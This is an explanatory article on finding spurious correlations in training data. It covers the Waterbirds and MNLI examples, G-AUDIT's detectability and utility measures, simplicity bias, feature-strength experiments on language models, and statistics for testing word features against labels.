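# Finding spurious correlations in training data before they bias a model

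## Spurious correlations and the two ways of dealing with them

A classifier is a computer model that assigns a label to an input, such as "toxic" or "harmless" to a comment, or "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia" to a chest X-ray. Developers usually train it on examples that people have already labelled, adjusting the model until its answers match the labels. Any property of the inputs that goes along with the label can help the model match it, even if the property is unrelated to the task. A *spurious correlation* is a link between a property of the input and the label that holds in the training data but not where the developers intend to use the model.

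Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, describe a well-known case. A model for detecting pneumonia, trained on X-rays from several American hospitals, had learned to detect a metal token that technicians lay in the corner of the image. Technicians at different hospitals put the token in slightly different places, so its position indicated the hospital, and pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others. Researchers have studied such failures under many names, including shortcut learning, the Clever Hans effect and simplicity bias. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, complain that each research community mostly cites its own work.

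Developers can deal with spurious correlations in two ways. They can examine the training data, identify the attributes a model is likely to wrongly rely on, and correct for them. Or they can change how the model trains, without examining the data, in the hope that it will rely less on such attributes.

### The Waterbirds training set

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made the example that most later work uses. They cut birds out of an existing collection of photographs and pasted each one onto a new background, either water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). Seabirds and waterfowl count as water birds, and every other species counts as a land bird. In the training set they put about 95% of each kind on its matching background. LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023), in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for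 Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, list the resulting counts:

| | Land background | Water background | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land birds | 3,498 | 184 | 3,682 |
| Water birds | 56 | 1,057 | 1,113 |
| Total | 3,554 | 1,241 | 4,795 |

A rule that labels an image "water bird" whenever the background is water, and "land bird" otherwise, is right on 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 of the 4,795 images, or 95.0%. Its accuracy is 0% on both the 184 land birds over water and the 56 water birds over land.

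The average hides this, and an ordinary test would too. If a developer set aside a random tenth of these images for testing, the rule would again score about 95%, because the backgrounds would match the birds just as often. In the official test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds, so the rule gets exactly half the images right.

The bird's shape and plumage are *core features*, properties of the input that determine the label for the intended task. The background is a *spurious feature*, an attribute that predicts the label only through a spurious correlation. Which features are core depends on the task. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, points out that if the aim were to sort the pictures by habitat, the background would be the relevant feature and the bird the spurious one. It also separates correlations that exist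 in the world (water birds do spend more time on water) from those caused by poor data collection, such as a photographer's signature that appears only on pictures of water birds. A table of counts looks the same in either case, so someone who knows the intended use still has to judge the correlation.

Researchers also disagree about what makes a correlation spurious. In statistics, a correlation is spurious if it is not causal, but Bell and Wang read 287 machine-learning papers and found only 12 that relied on a causal definition. The most common criterion was whether the correlation carries over to new data (44% of the papers), followed by whether it is relevant to the task (36%). Defining a spurious correlation as one that fails in the model's intended uses follows the majority, and makes it explicit that the definition depends partly on the developer's intentions.

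*Standard training*, also called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), picks the model parameters $\theta$ that minimise the average loss over the $n$ training examples:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(f_\theta(x_i),y_i)$$

Here $f_\theta(x_i)$ is the model's answer on input $x_i$, $y_i$ is the correct label, and the loss $\ell$ grows as the answer gets worse. Every example counts equally, so the 56 water birds on land contribute 1.2% of the terms.

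A *group* is the set of examples that share a label and a value of the spurious feature, so Waterbirds has four groups. The 240 images whose background is typical of the other label are *bias-conflicting examples*. *Worst-group accuracy* is the model's lowest accuracy on any group.

Sagawa and colleagues applied standard training to a ResNet-50, a common image network, pretrained on a large general photo collection. The model fitted the training set perfectly, including the rare groups. Its accuracy on test images averaged 97.3% (weighting the groups as in the training set) but was only 60.0% on the worst group. It beat the background rule on both measures, so it had learned something about birds.

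### Correlation, exploitation and harm

People often conflate three claims about a spurious correlation: that it exists in the data, that a trained model uses it, and that using it does harm.

Counting is enough to show that a correlation exists. MNLI is a collection of sentence pairs labeled by whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) report that the odds of a contradiction are 2.86 times as high when the word "never" is present as when it is absent. They note that this does not show whether a model trained on MNLI relies on the word. A model *exploits* a feature if the feature changes its prediction, and showing that takes an experiment on the model. In their experiment, a large language model rewrites a sentence pair to remove the suspicious pattern while keeping the correct label the same. They then check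 whether the classifier's probability for the associated label drops.

After training on the same data, the language model BERT exploited nine of ten patterns and the closely related RoBERTa exploited six. In a sentiment task, the method found no exploited patterns. The exact counts may be imprecise, because when a text contained several patterns, the rewrite usually removed them together, and the effect of one could then be attributed to another. Even so, the difference between the two models is hard to explain from their shared training data.

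A model cannot exploit a spurious correlation if it cannot detect the attribute involved. In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) give the example of digits whose colour predicts the label, which a model limited to greyscale cannot use. They also built a set of animal and plant photographs from Asia and Europe in which a simple classifier could predict the region no better than chance, so a link between region and label had little practical effect. An attribute's utility (how much information it gives about the label) is therefore separate from its detectability (how well a model can recover it from the input).

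How much a model relies on a spurious correlation also depends on how it is trained. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped standard training after one pass through Waterbirds, the network's accuracy was 93.8% on average and 6.7% on the worst group, close to what a rule based only on the background would score. Training to convergence raised worst-group accuracy to 60.0%, although the correlation in the data was 95% both times. Someone who inspects only the data before training can therefore overestimate or underestimate how much the model will exploit a correlation.

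The harm a spurious correlation does depends on where the model is used. Bell and Wang describe a correlation between the tides and the brightness of the night, which arises because both follow the phase of the moon. Brightness does not cause tides, but a model that predicted tides from it might do fairly well. The pneumonia model might likewise look accurate at the hospitals whose tokens it had learned and then fail at a new one. A model can also harm particular people without being moved to a new setting. Bell and colleagues cite hate-speech detectors that respond to dialect and so raise disproportionately many false alarms.

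### What "from training data alone" permits

A method that inspects only the training data can use the inputs, the labels and any metadata recorded with them, such as the hospital or scanner. It can also use general-purpose pretrained models, such as a language model to propose patterns or an image model to describe pictures. It cannot use *group annotations*, which mark in advance which examples have the spurious feature, or reports of failures in use.

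Most developers work under the same restriction. Delzer and Bender note that group annotations are rarely available in practice. Zheng, Ye and Zhang write in *ShortcutProbe* that producing these annotations takes expert knowledge and a lot of labour, and that the annotations miss subtle cues such as a few particular pixels.

Many methods advertised as independent of group annotations still partly depend on them. Zheng and colleagues observe that methods which infer the groups in the training set still tend to use annotated validation data, the separate examples on which researchers choose a method's settings. This is a real advantage in Waterbirds, where water birds on land make up 1.2% of the training images but 11% of the validation images (133 of 1,199). A researcher who picks settings by worst-group accuracy on that validation set is using information that the training data do not contain.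 Sagawa and colleagues acknowledge this, and expect tuning to be harder and noisier when the validation set is as skewed as the training set.

The same column can also serve as either metadata or a group annotation. CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, has columns for gender, eyeglasses, smiling and other attributes. The gender column is metadata if a method searches all the columns for suspicious links, but a group annotation if the method's designer chose it because they already knew gender was the problem.

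A pretrained model used to check another model may rely on the same spurious correlations. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023), Li, Evtimov and colleagues found that many pictures of cartons in ImageNet, the standard image-classification collection, carry a Chinese watermark. Laying a similar watermark over every test image cut a ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%. CLIP, a general-purpose model trained on captioned web images, also relied on the watermark, and its accuracy on cartons rose by 12 points when the watermark was present. Li and colleagues suspect this is because web-scale image collections contain many watermarked cartons.

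### From inspection to training-side intervention

Surveys classify methods in several ways. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) groups them by the part of the training pipeline they change, so methods that first identify the affected examples fall in the same class as methods that only alter the optimisation. Li and colleagues group methods by how much information about the spurious feature each one requires in advance. A related approach is to order methods by how closely a person or program examines the data before the final model is trained, which gives a three-point scale.

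Methods at one end of the range inspect the data without training a model on the task. In the discovery stage of Ravuru and Srivastava's method, a language model reads batches of training texts without their labels, proposes patterns and writes each one as a line of code. A statistical test then compares the patterns with the labels. The output is a readable list of suspected spurious correlations.

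A *preliminary training run* falls between the two approaches. It is a short or throwaway run whose errors or outputs are used to sort the training examples. *Just Train Twice* (2021) uses the examples that a first model misclassifies as a proxy for the rare groups, and gives them more weight when training a second model. This finds affected examples but doesn't identify what they have in common.

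*Training-side intervention*, at the far end, changes the loss, the optimiser, the architecture or the starting model without basing the change on what the data contain. It doesn't require a list of suspected spurious features, but it does require an assumption about what such features are like. Li and colleagues cite a theoretical result that no method can remove spurious features without such an assumption. A generic change can also make performance worse. In experiments by Sagawa and colleagues, a much stronger penalty on large weights, a common guard against overfitting, reduced the worst-group accuracy of standard training on Waterbirds from 60.0% to 21.3%.

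Their own method, group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), replaces the average loss with the loss of the worst group:

$$\min_\theta \max_{g}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\ell(f_\theta(x),y)\mid g\right]$$

With the same strong penalty it reached 84.6%. Group DRO changes the loss, but it requires the group $g$ of every training example. It can therefore serve as a repair once inspection or a preliminary run has supplied the groups. So can reweighting the examples or retraining only a network's last layer.

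### The other test sets

Results on Waterbirds alone would be weak evidence for any of these methods. Bell and colleagues found that the best method on Waterbirds was the second worst on NICO++, another image collection, and LaBonte and colleagues note that some Waterbirds labels are wrong. Five other test sets recur in the literature:

- CelebA: faces labelled blond or not blond, with gender as the spurious feature.
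- CivilComments: online comments labelled toxic or not, with the mention of a demographic identity, such as a religion, as the spurious feature.
- MNLI with HANS: the sentence pairs of MNLI for training, and for testing HANS, a set by McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, that includes many pairs on which judging by shared words gives the wrong answer.
- ISIC: images of skin lesions labelled benign or malignant, with coloured patches that appear only in benign cases.
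- UrbanCars: composite pictures by Li and colleagues of city and country cars, in which the background and a second object each match the car 95% of the time.

MNLI contains 2,158 examples that support the word-overlap shortcut and 261 that contradict it. McCoy and colleagues trained four models on MNLI. All four did well on ordinary MNLI test pairs, but in most cases they scored below 10% on the HANS pairs where the shortcut fails, even though guessing would score 50%.

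ISIC has no images of malignant lesions with a patch, so *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) added patches to 479 malignant test images to measure accuracy on that group.

UrbanCars has two spurious features and eight groups. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) counts 8,000 training images. Both features agree with the label in 90.25% of them, and both disagree in 0.25%, about 20 images. In *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026), a model trained the standard way scores 98.5% on test images with the same mix of groups as the training data, but 20.0% on the worst group.

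CelebA is the hardest case for methods that search the training data. LaBonte and colleagues found that 24.2% of the women in its training set are blond, compared with 2.0% of the men. Since most people of either gender are not blond, the best guess from gender alone is "not blond" for everybody, which is right 85% of the time and no better than ignoring gender. Yet Sagawa and colleagues got only 41.1% accuracy on the worst group with standard training. A search for attributes that nearly solve the task on their own would miss gender in CelebA, although it would catch the background in Waterbirds.

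## Why models exploit some correlations and ignore others

Gender in CelebA reveals something about hair colour without ever changing the best guess, so accuracy is too coarse a measure of what an attribute reveals about the label. *Mutual information*, a quantity from information theory, is finer. It measures how much knowing an attribute $A$ reduces uncertainty about the label $Y$:

$$MI(A;Y)=H(Y)-H(Y\mid A)$$

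The entropy $H(Y)=-\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y)$ is the uncertainty about the label $Y$ in bits. It is 1 for a fair coin and 0 when the answer is certain. $H(Y\mid A)$ is the average uncertainty that remains after learning the attribute $A$. The attribute's *utility* is the difference, $H(Y)-H(Y\mid A)$.

In the Waterbirds training set, 23.2% of the images show water birds, so the entropy of the label is 0.78 bits. Water birds appear in only 1.6% of the images with a land background, which leaves 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the label, and in 85.2% of those with a water background, which leaves 0.61 bits. The average, weighted by the 3,554 land and 1,241 water backgrounds, is 0.24 bits, so the utility of the background is 0.78 − 0.24 = 0.54 bits, or 69% of the uncertainty about the label. The same calculation for gender in CelebA gives about 0.08 bits out of 0.61. Because this isn't zero, a search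 by mutual information could find gender where a search by accuracy would not.

### Detectability

A model can exploit only what it can detect in the input, so Pavlak, Drenkow and colleagues (2023) measure detectability alongside utility in *Data AUDIT*. They split the images into parts, typically three, and train a network on all but one part to predict the attribute $A$. This surrogate network, used only to test whether the attribute is visible, then predicts it for the held-out part. They repeat this for each part until every image has a prediction $\hat A$. Detectability is the mutual information between $A$ and $\hat A$. They rescale both measures to correct for chance and for the number of categories, so the scores run from about 0 to 1 and are not in bits.

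A surrogate can sometimes predict an attribute that is not in the image. Pavlak and colleagues showed this with an "invisible artifact". They left a set of skin images unchanged and invented an attribute that was more common among malignant cases. Networks trained to predict the attribute did well above chance because they could recognise malignancy and guess the attribute from that.

The remedy is to ask how well the surrogate predicts the attribute among images with the same label:

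$$MI(A;\hat A\mid Y)=H(\hat A\mid Y)-H(\hat A\mid A,Y)$$

This measure correctly gave the invisible artefact zero detectability. The correction only slightly reduced sensitivity to artefacts that were present. When Pavlak and colleagues added random noise to images, the conditional measure detected it even when the noise was so faint that the surrogate's predictions were only moderately good.

Conditioning on the label is right when the label causes the input, as when a disease changes how skin looks, but it misleads when the input causes the label. Suppose that 10% of patients have a wound and 10% have an infection, independently, and that either one is always fatal and nothing else is. Among those who died, everyone without a wound had the infection, while only 10% of those with a wound did. A surrogate whose input showed signs of infection but not of wounds could therefore still predict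 wounds among the dead. Statisticians call such a shared outcome a *collider*, and conditioning on it creates an association between its causes.

### The G-AUDIT studies

Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues extended the method from images to text and tables in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (2025), calling the extended version G-AUDIT. When the label causes the input, they train a separate surrogate for each value of the label, so that no surrogate can use the label as a clue. They don't condition on the label when the input causes it.

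Their largest image study used the training set of ISIC 2019, which has 25,331 images of skin lesions. They reduced its diagnoses to malignant or benign and audited seven recorded attributes:

| Attribute | Detectability | Utility | Surrogate's F1 | F1 from a trained malignancy model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 0.862 | 0.052 | 0.952 | 0.981 |
| Image height | 0.887 | 0.050 | 0.918 | 0.948 |
| Image width | 0.865 | 0.048 | 0.510 | 0.583 |
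| Age | 0.112 | 0.035 | 0.292 | 0.334 |
| Anatomical location | 0.169 | 0.012 | 0.288 | 0.624 |
| Sex | 0.168 | 0.003 | 0.736 | 0.768 |
| Skin colour (Fitzpatrick scale) | 0.424 | 0.000 | 0.538 | 0.632 |

F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms, here averaged over the attribute's values. For the last column, Drenkow and colleagues froze a network already trained to recognise malignancy and trained only a new final layer to predict the attribute.

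The year and the size of the image rank above age, sex and skin colour, which an auditor would probably check first. Year and size have no medical meaning, but they can indicate which camera or clinic an image came from. Drenkow and colleagues had resized and cropped every image to the same dimensions before the audit, but the surrogate models could still recover the original height. Skin colour shows why detectability and utility both matter. It is fairly easy to detect but has no measurable utility, so using it as a shortcut would not help a model predict the diagnosis.

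ICT&Health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (2026) describes how differences between clinics produce such correlations. One clinic in a skin-cancer dataset treated mainly high-risk patients, and the other was a general practice with far fewer cancers. The clinics used different cameras, and one often placed a ruler in the picture to track a lesion's growth. A model could learn to associate the camera or the ruler with cancer.

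The health-record study covered 5,201 short passages from medical notes, each centred on a word that may stigmatise the patient. The three tasks concerned the patient's credibility, compliance, and appearance or demeanour. A model has to distinguish "the patient claims to brush their teeth" from a reference to insurance claims, for example. Clinical specialty had higher utility than race or sex for compliance and for appearance. The models could still be biased by race or sex, because specialty is tied to both. The obstetrics patients were all female, and about 95% of the paediatric patients were Black. Whether the text causes the label is debatable here, so Drenkow and colleagues calculated detectability with and without conditioning and found a fairly small difference.

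The G-AUDIT study of intensive care used 34,386 patient records from MIMIC-III, a public collection, with death as the label. Many of the most detectable attributes were missing values. For instance, the table marked a missing temperature with a negative number, which any model can detect. Whether staff took a measurement may reflect a hospital's habits more than the patient's condition. Ventilator use and drugs such as dopamine were also highly detectable, but these are plausible evidence of how ill someone is. G-AUDIT can't distinguish between these two kinds of attributes, so a clinician has to decide which ones a model may use.

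To find out how much a utility as small as 0.05 could harm a model's performance, Drenkow and colleagues inserted an artefact that any model can detect, such as a watermark in a fixed position. The artefact matched the label perfectly at first. They then flipped it in more and more randomly chosen examples to lower its utility, and trained a new model at each level. They tested each model on data where the artefact always pointed to the wrong label, and measured AUC, the probability that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing). At utilities observed in the skin data, AUC fell by about 0.2. Some attributes in the intensive-care data had enough utility for a similar drop.

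This estimate is deliberately pessimistic, since few real attributes are perfectly detectable and a correlation rarely reverses completely when a model moves to a new hospital. But it is made for each attribute separately, and year, height and width together may identify a clinic better than any one of them does.

*Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization* covers 13 clinical datasets and 207,487 patients, and reports that ordinary testing overestimated accuracy by an average of 20% because of biases in how hospitals acquired the data. An estimate that corrected for these biases came within an average of 4% of the models' measured performance on outside data.

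The best direct evidence that utility and detectability predict exploitation comes from the earlier experiments by Pavlak and colleagues, who added artefacts of several types and strengths to skin images. The method classed 32 of 36 combinations as visible. The other four involved very light image compression, which had almost no effect on the trained models. Among artefacts of equal utility, the more detectable ones caused larger drops in AUC (rank correlations between 0.72 and 0.80). However, these artefacts were artificial and added to a single image collection, and the G-AUDIT rankings of natural attributes have not been tested as directly. The last column of the table shows that a malignancy model's internal representation contains the year, but not that the year changes its diagnosis.

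G-AUDIT also ranks only attributes that someone has recorded. The coloured patches in benign ISIC images would not appear in a ranking like the one above, because none of its seven columns records them.

### Simplicity bias

Utility and detectability describe one attribute at a time, but how much a model relies on one feature also depends on how easily it can learn the others. *Simplicity bias* is the tendency of neural networks to rely on simple features even when more complex ones predict the label just as well.

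Shah and colleagues (2020) trained a variety of networks on images that each join a handwritten digit and a photograph of a vehicle. A 0 always comes with a car and a 1 with a truck, so either half is enough to determine the label. The networks' predictions depended entirely on the digit, and swapping the vehicle did not change them. Larger networks and several standard remedies did not help. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) revisits this experiment and finds that networks also learn the vehicle, if one examines only their strongest internal components, so a network can learn a feature that does not affect its predictions.

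Researchers disagree about where the bias comes from. Some attribute it to gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights step by step to reduce the loss. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) summarises work by others who found the bias even in networks with random weights, which suggests that it comes from the architecture. If so, changing the optimiser alone is unlikely to remove it.

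### Predictivity and availability

A model can rely on a spurious feature even when that feature predicts the label less well than the core feature does. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's *predictivity*, which is how reliably it indicates the label, from its *availability*, which is how easily a model can extract it from the input and use it. Availability is similar to detectability, but a surrogate trained to find an attribute can detect it fully even when it is less available than a competing feature.

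They built artificial data in which each example has two hidden numbers, a spurious one $z_s$ and a core one $z_c$. The sign of each number matches the label with a chosen probability, which is the feature's predictivity. The model sees only a mixture of the two:

$$x=\alpha_s z_s w_s+\alpha_c z_c w_c$$

Here $w_s$ and $w_c$ are random directions in a 100-dimensional space, and the factors $\alpha_s$ and $\alpha_c$ set how large each feature is in the input. Multiplying $z_s$ by 64 changes the feature's availability but not its mutual information with the label, since dividing by 64 recovers the original value.

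Some reliance on the spurious feature is reasonable, because the best possible classifier uses both features. Hermann and colleagues therefore measured how much more a trained network relied on it than that classifier did. When both features were right 90% of the time, networks relied more on the more available one. When the gap in availability was large enough, they did so even if that feature was less predictive. The bias grew with network depth. Linear models showed little of it, but one hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it.

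Their theory gives a simple rule for a wide two-layer network with ReLU units, the most common kind of nonlinear unit. If $\mu_s$ and $\mu_c$ are the average sizes of the two hidden numbers in the direction of the correct label, the network is more sensitive to the spurious feature whenever

$$\alpha_s\mu_s>\alpha_c\mu_c$$

In their data, a feature that is right 90% of the time has $\mu=1.28$, and one that is right 60% of the time has $\mu=0.25$. By this rule, the less accurate feature dominates once it is about five times as available. The rule predicts which feature dominates but not by how much, and it relies on an approximation in which the examples of each class lie close together.

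Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, argue that this approximation hides part of the problem. In their analysis of a linear network, the examples form clusters, and most examples belong to clusters that share the spurious feature. If the clusters lie in perpendicular directions, the weight that the trained network gives to the direction of cluster $k$ has the size

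$$w_k=\frac{\pi_k\lVert\mu_k\rVert}{\sigma^2+\pi_k\lVert\mu_k\rVert^2}$$

where $\pi_k$ is the cluster's share of the data, $\mu_k$ its centre and $\sigma^2$ the average spread within clusters. With no spread, $\pi_k$ cancels out and the size of a cluster makes no difference. With a spread of 0.1 and centres at distance 1, a cluster holding 47.5% of the data gets a weight of 0.83 and one holding 2.5% gets 0.20. Real images of the same kind vary a great deal, so even a linear model can favour the majority's features.

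Hermann and colleagues resampled Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs, so that the bird predicted the label 99% of the time, and varied how well the background predicted it. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on bias-conflicting images, where the background suggests the wrong label, fell far more than it would for an ideal classifier. They then made the background less available to the model by enlarging the bird, removing patches of background, or removing the background's colour. Each change improved accuracy on the bias-conflicting images, even though the correlation between background and label stayed the same. These gains therefore could not have been predicted from that correlation alone.

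Lim and colleagues measured a feature's availability during training by how closely the feature aligns with the directions in which the network learns fastest. In Waterbirds and CelebA, the spurious labels were more available than the true ones. They had picked those spurious labels by examining a trained network's predictions, so the measure explained a failure they already knew about instead of predicting one. They also report that the measure can miss a spurious feature when a stronger one is present.

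### The order of learning and the amount of data

Gradient descent tends to learn the more available feature first. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) gives a condition for the simplest case, a linear model with one core and one spurious input. Let $\beta_c$ and $\beta_s$ be the strengths of the two features, and $\alpha$ the share of examples in which the spurious feature agrees with the label. The spurious feature dominates learning if

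$$\beta_s(2\alpha-1)>\beta_c$$

The two sides are the average pull each feature exerts on the model's weights at the start of training. In Waterbirds, where the spurious feature agrees with the label in 95% of training examples, it needs to be only 11% stronger than the core feature, whereas at 75% agreement it would have to be twice as strong.

A spurious feature that a network learns early can keep its influence throughout training. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, analysed a two-layer network for which the core feature is whether two inputs differ, and the spurious feature is a third input that usually matches the label. The network's response to the spurious input grows exponentially at first. Once the network classifies most examples confidently, their loss is too small to drive much further learning, so the core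 feature stays suppressed. LaBonte and Muthukumar proved that accuracy approaches 100% on the majority and 0% on the minority, even with enough data to learn the core feature without the spurious one present. The proof requires the minority's share to shrink towards zero as the number of inputs grows. With a fixed share, their simulations suggest that the network eventually learns the core feature but retains the spurious one. Similarly, the Waterbirds network's worst-group accuracy rose with longer training but stayed far below its average accuracy. Related theory on how groups separate early in training underlies methods that use a preliminary training run.

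More data can also change which feature wins. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as compression: the best model is the one that gives the shortest total description of itself and of the labels. For $N$ examples, a model $p$ costs

$$L(p)+N\cdot D(p)$$

where $L(p)$ is the number of bits needed to describe the model and $D(p)$ is the number of bits per example wasted by its imperfect predictions. A simple spurious rule has a small $L$ and a larger $D$. The core rule becomes the cheaper choice when

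$$N>\frac{L(\text{core})-L(\text{spurious})}{D(\text{spurious})-D(\text{core})}$$

If the core rule takes 10,000 more bits to describe and saves a tenth of a bit per example, the model switches to it at 100,000 examples. Marty and colleagues tested the theory on handwritten digits with a spurious colour and found a correlation of 0.976 between the predicted and observed switching points across all their configurations.

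In one of those configurations, more data made the problem worse. Each image carried one of many small watermarks, which predicted the label better than the digit's shape did but took many examples to learn. Networks relied on the digit when the training set was moderate in size and on the watermarks when it was larger. A developer therefore can't assume that collecting more of the same data will remove a spurious correlation. The theory so far covers only cleanly separable features, and Marty and colleagues expect a more gradual blend in realistic tasks.

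Which correlations a model exploits also depends on the optimiser. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the basic training algorithm, with a newer optimiser called Muon on digits with a spurious pixel. When the pixel was faint, SGD did better because it concentrated on the digit, which was the more prominent feature. When the pixel was bright, SGD concentrated on the pixel instead, and Muon, which learned both features at once, did better. A score calculated from the data alone therefore cannot be right for both optimisers.

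### Feature strength in language models

The evidence is more mixed for language models. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* compares training data in which 10% or 90% of the examples carry a spurious correlation, and finds that models often, but not always, do worse at the higher level. One reason may be that models rely on some features much more readily than others.

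Researchers have measured which features models prefer by training them on data where two features predict the label equally well. In one experiment, every passage in one class was code with Spanish text and every passage in the other was English prose, so a language model could tell the classes apart either by language or by whether the passage was code. When the researchers tested the trained model on Spanish prose and English code, it sorted the passages by language.

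They ran such contests among 37 features, including tone, jargon, lying and planted words, on the small open model Qwen3-1.7B. There were 663 workable pairs, and they trained on each pair in both orientations. To score a contest between features $i$ and $j$, they took the average log-odds with which the classifier followed $i$ over $j$ on the mixed passages. A single number per feature, its *strength* $s$, predicts this margin:

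$$d_{ij}\approx s_i-s_j$$

The strengths work like chess ratings. When the researchers left out one pair and predicted its result from strengths calculated on the others, they were right 92.4% of the time. If one feature beat a second and the second beat a third, the first almost always beat the third.

Language and "leetspeak" (replacing letters with digits) were among the strongest features, while lying, harmfulness, sycophancy and a model's references to itself as an AI were among the weakest. This is a problem for classifiers meant to catch such behaviour. For example, if all the sycophantic replies in the training data share a style, the classifier is likely to learn the style instead.

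The researchers also trained *probes*, simple linear classifiers that take a language model's internal activations as input. How strongly a probe relied on a feature closely tracked how far the feature shifted the average activations, which one can measure before training the probe. This measurement was a much less reliable predictor for fine-tuning, which changes the whole model. Naming the intended feature in the prompt usually made a fine-tuned classifier rely on it more but barely affected a probe.

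A rating is less useful when two features are closely matched. In these cases, about 40% of fine-tuning runs produced a classifier that gave the same answer to nearly every input, and retraining on the same data sometimes changed which feature the model learned. Occasionally, it also mattered which way the features were paired. When confident passages were happy and hedged ones sad, the model learned mood, but when the pairing was reversed, it learned confidence.

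The researchers could often break a correlation by adding examples in which the features disagreed, and the number of these examples mattered more than their share of the data. In another test, they added only one of the two missing combinations, such as English code, labelled by the weaker feature. The classifier then handled the other combination correctly in 69% of cases, and most of the failures involved lying and similar behaviours.

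These contests are artificial because another language model wrote most of the passages and the two features always coincided in training, whereas most real correlations have exceptions. The researchers also left most of the execution to AI agents, did not review the code in detail, and estimated about an 80% chance that their overall account is correct. However, the ranking was similar in four other language models, with rank correlations of 0.82 to 0.92 for fine-tuning. That fits evidence that biases agree closely across 89 image models, though BERT and RoBERTa exploited different numbers of patterns after training on the same sentence pairs.

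## Testing readable features against the labels

The oldest form of data inspection is to list features that a person can read and test each one against the label. Nobody has to record the simplest features of a text in advance, because a program can measure a sentence's length or check whether it contains the word "never" directly from the text.

Researchers developed this approach mostly on *natural language inference*, the task in MNLI. Each example is a pair of sentences, a premise and then a hypothesis, labeled "entailment" (the premise implies the hypothesis), "contradiction" or "neutral". To build MNLI and its predecessor SNLI, researchers asked online workers to write one hypothesis for each label from a given premise. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) found that the workers fell into habits. For a premise about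 a woman selling bamboo sticks, one worker wrote, as the contradiction, that she was not taking money for them.

### A negation word and the label "contradiction"

Sagawa and colleagues marked every MNLI hypothesis that contains "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing". *Mind the GAP* (2024) lists the resulting counts for 206,175 training pairs. Merging the entailment and neutral pairs gives a 2×2 table:

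| | Contradiction | Other label | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation word | 11,158 | 3,513 | 14,671 |
| No negation word | 57,498 | 134,006 | 191,504 |
| Total | 68,656 | 137,519 | 206,175 |

Contradictions make up 76.1% of the pairs with a negation word and 33.3% of all pairs. *Pointwise mutual information* (PMI) is the logarithm of the ratio between these two shares. For a word $w$ and a label $y$,

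$$PMI(w,y)=\log_2\frac{p(w,y)}{p(w)\,p(y)}=\log_2\frac{p(y\mid w)}{p(y)}$$

Here it is log₂(0.761/0.333) = 1.19 bits. It would be zero if the word and the label were independent.

The *odds ratio* compares the odds of a contradiction with and without the word. If $a$ and $b$ are the two counts in the first row and $c$ and $d$ those in the second,

$$OR=\frac{a/b}{c/d}=\frac{11{,}158/3{,}513}{57{,}498/134{,}006}=7.4$$

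The figure of 2.86 that Ravuru and Srivastava report is for "never" alone.

The *z-statistic* measures how far the observed share $\hat p$ lies from the share $p_0$ that one would expect by chance, given that the word occurs $n$ times:

$$z=\frac{\hat p-p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}}$$

With three equally common labels $p_0$ is 1/3, so $z$ is about 110. Chance alone rarely produces a value above 3.

These statistics can rank features very differently. A word that occurs once, in a contradiction, has a PMI of 1.58 bits, higher than the negation words, but its $z$ is only 1.4. Gururangan and colleagues dealt with rare words by adding 100 to every count before calculating PMI. This word's counts then become 101, 100 and 100, and its PMI falls almost to zero.

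Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) point out in *Competency Problems* that PMI also misses common words that lean mildly toward a label. When they ranked the words of SNLI by $z$, the top two for "neutral" were "for" and "to", and the top word for "entailment" was "there". Models pick up such leanings. Gardner and colleagues gave single words as input to a language model trained on SNLI. Its average probability for a label was higher on the 50 words with the highest $z$ for that label than on the 50 with the lowest, by 14.7 points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. Single-word inputs are unnatural, so the effect within whole sentences may differ.

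Mutual information makes the negation words look harmless because it averages over all examples, and only 7% of hypotheses contain one. Knowing whether a hypothesis contains a negation word removes just 0.04 of the 0.92 bits of uncertainty about whether the pair is a contradiction. Yet when Sagawa and colleagues trained BERT the standard way and split the test pairs into six groups by label and negation, its accuracy was 82.5% on average but 65.7% on the worst group. An auditor who ranks features by mutual information alone could overlook a rare feature that strongly predicts the label when it occurs.

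### Testing thousands of features

SNLI contains about 28,000 different words. Even if none of them were linked to the label, a test at the 1% significance level would flag about 280 words for each label. The simplest remedy is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. This raises the required $z$ for SNLI to about 5, and Gardner and colleagues still found a very large number of words correlated with a label.

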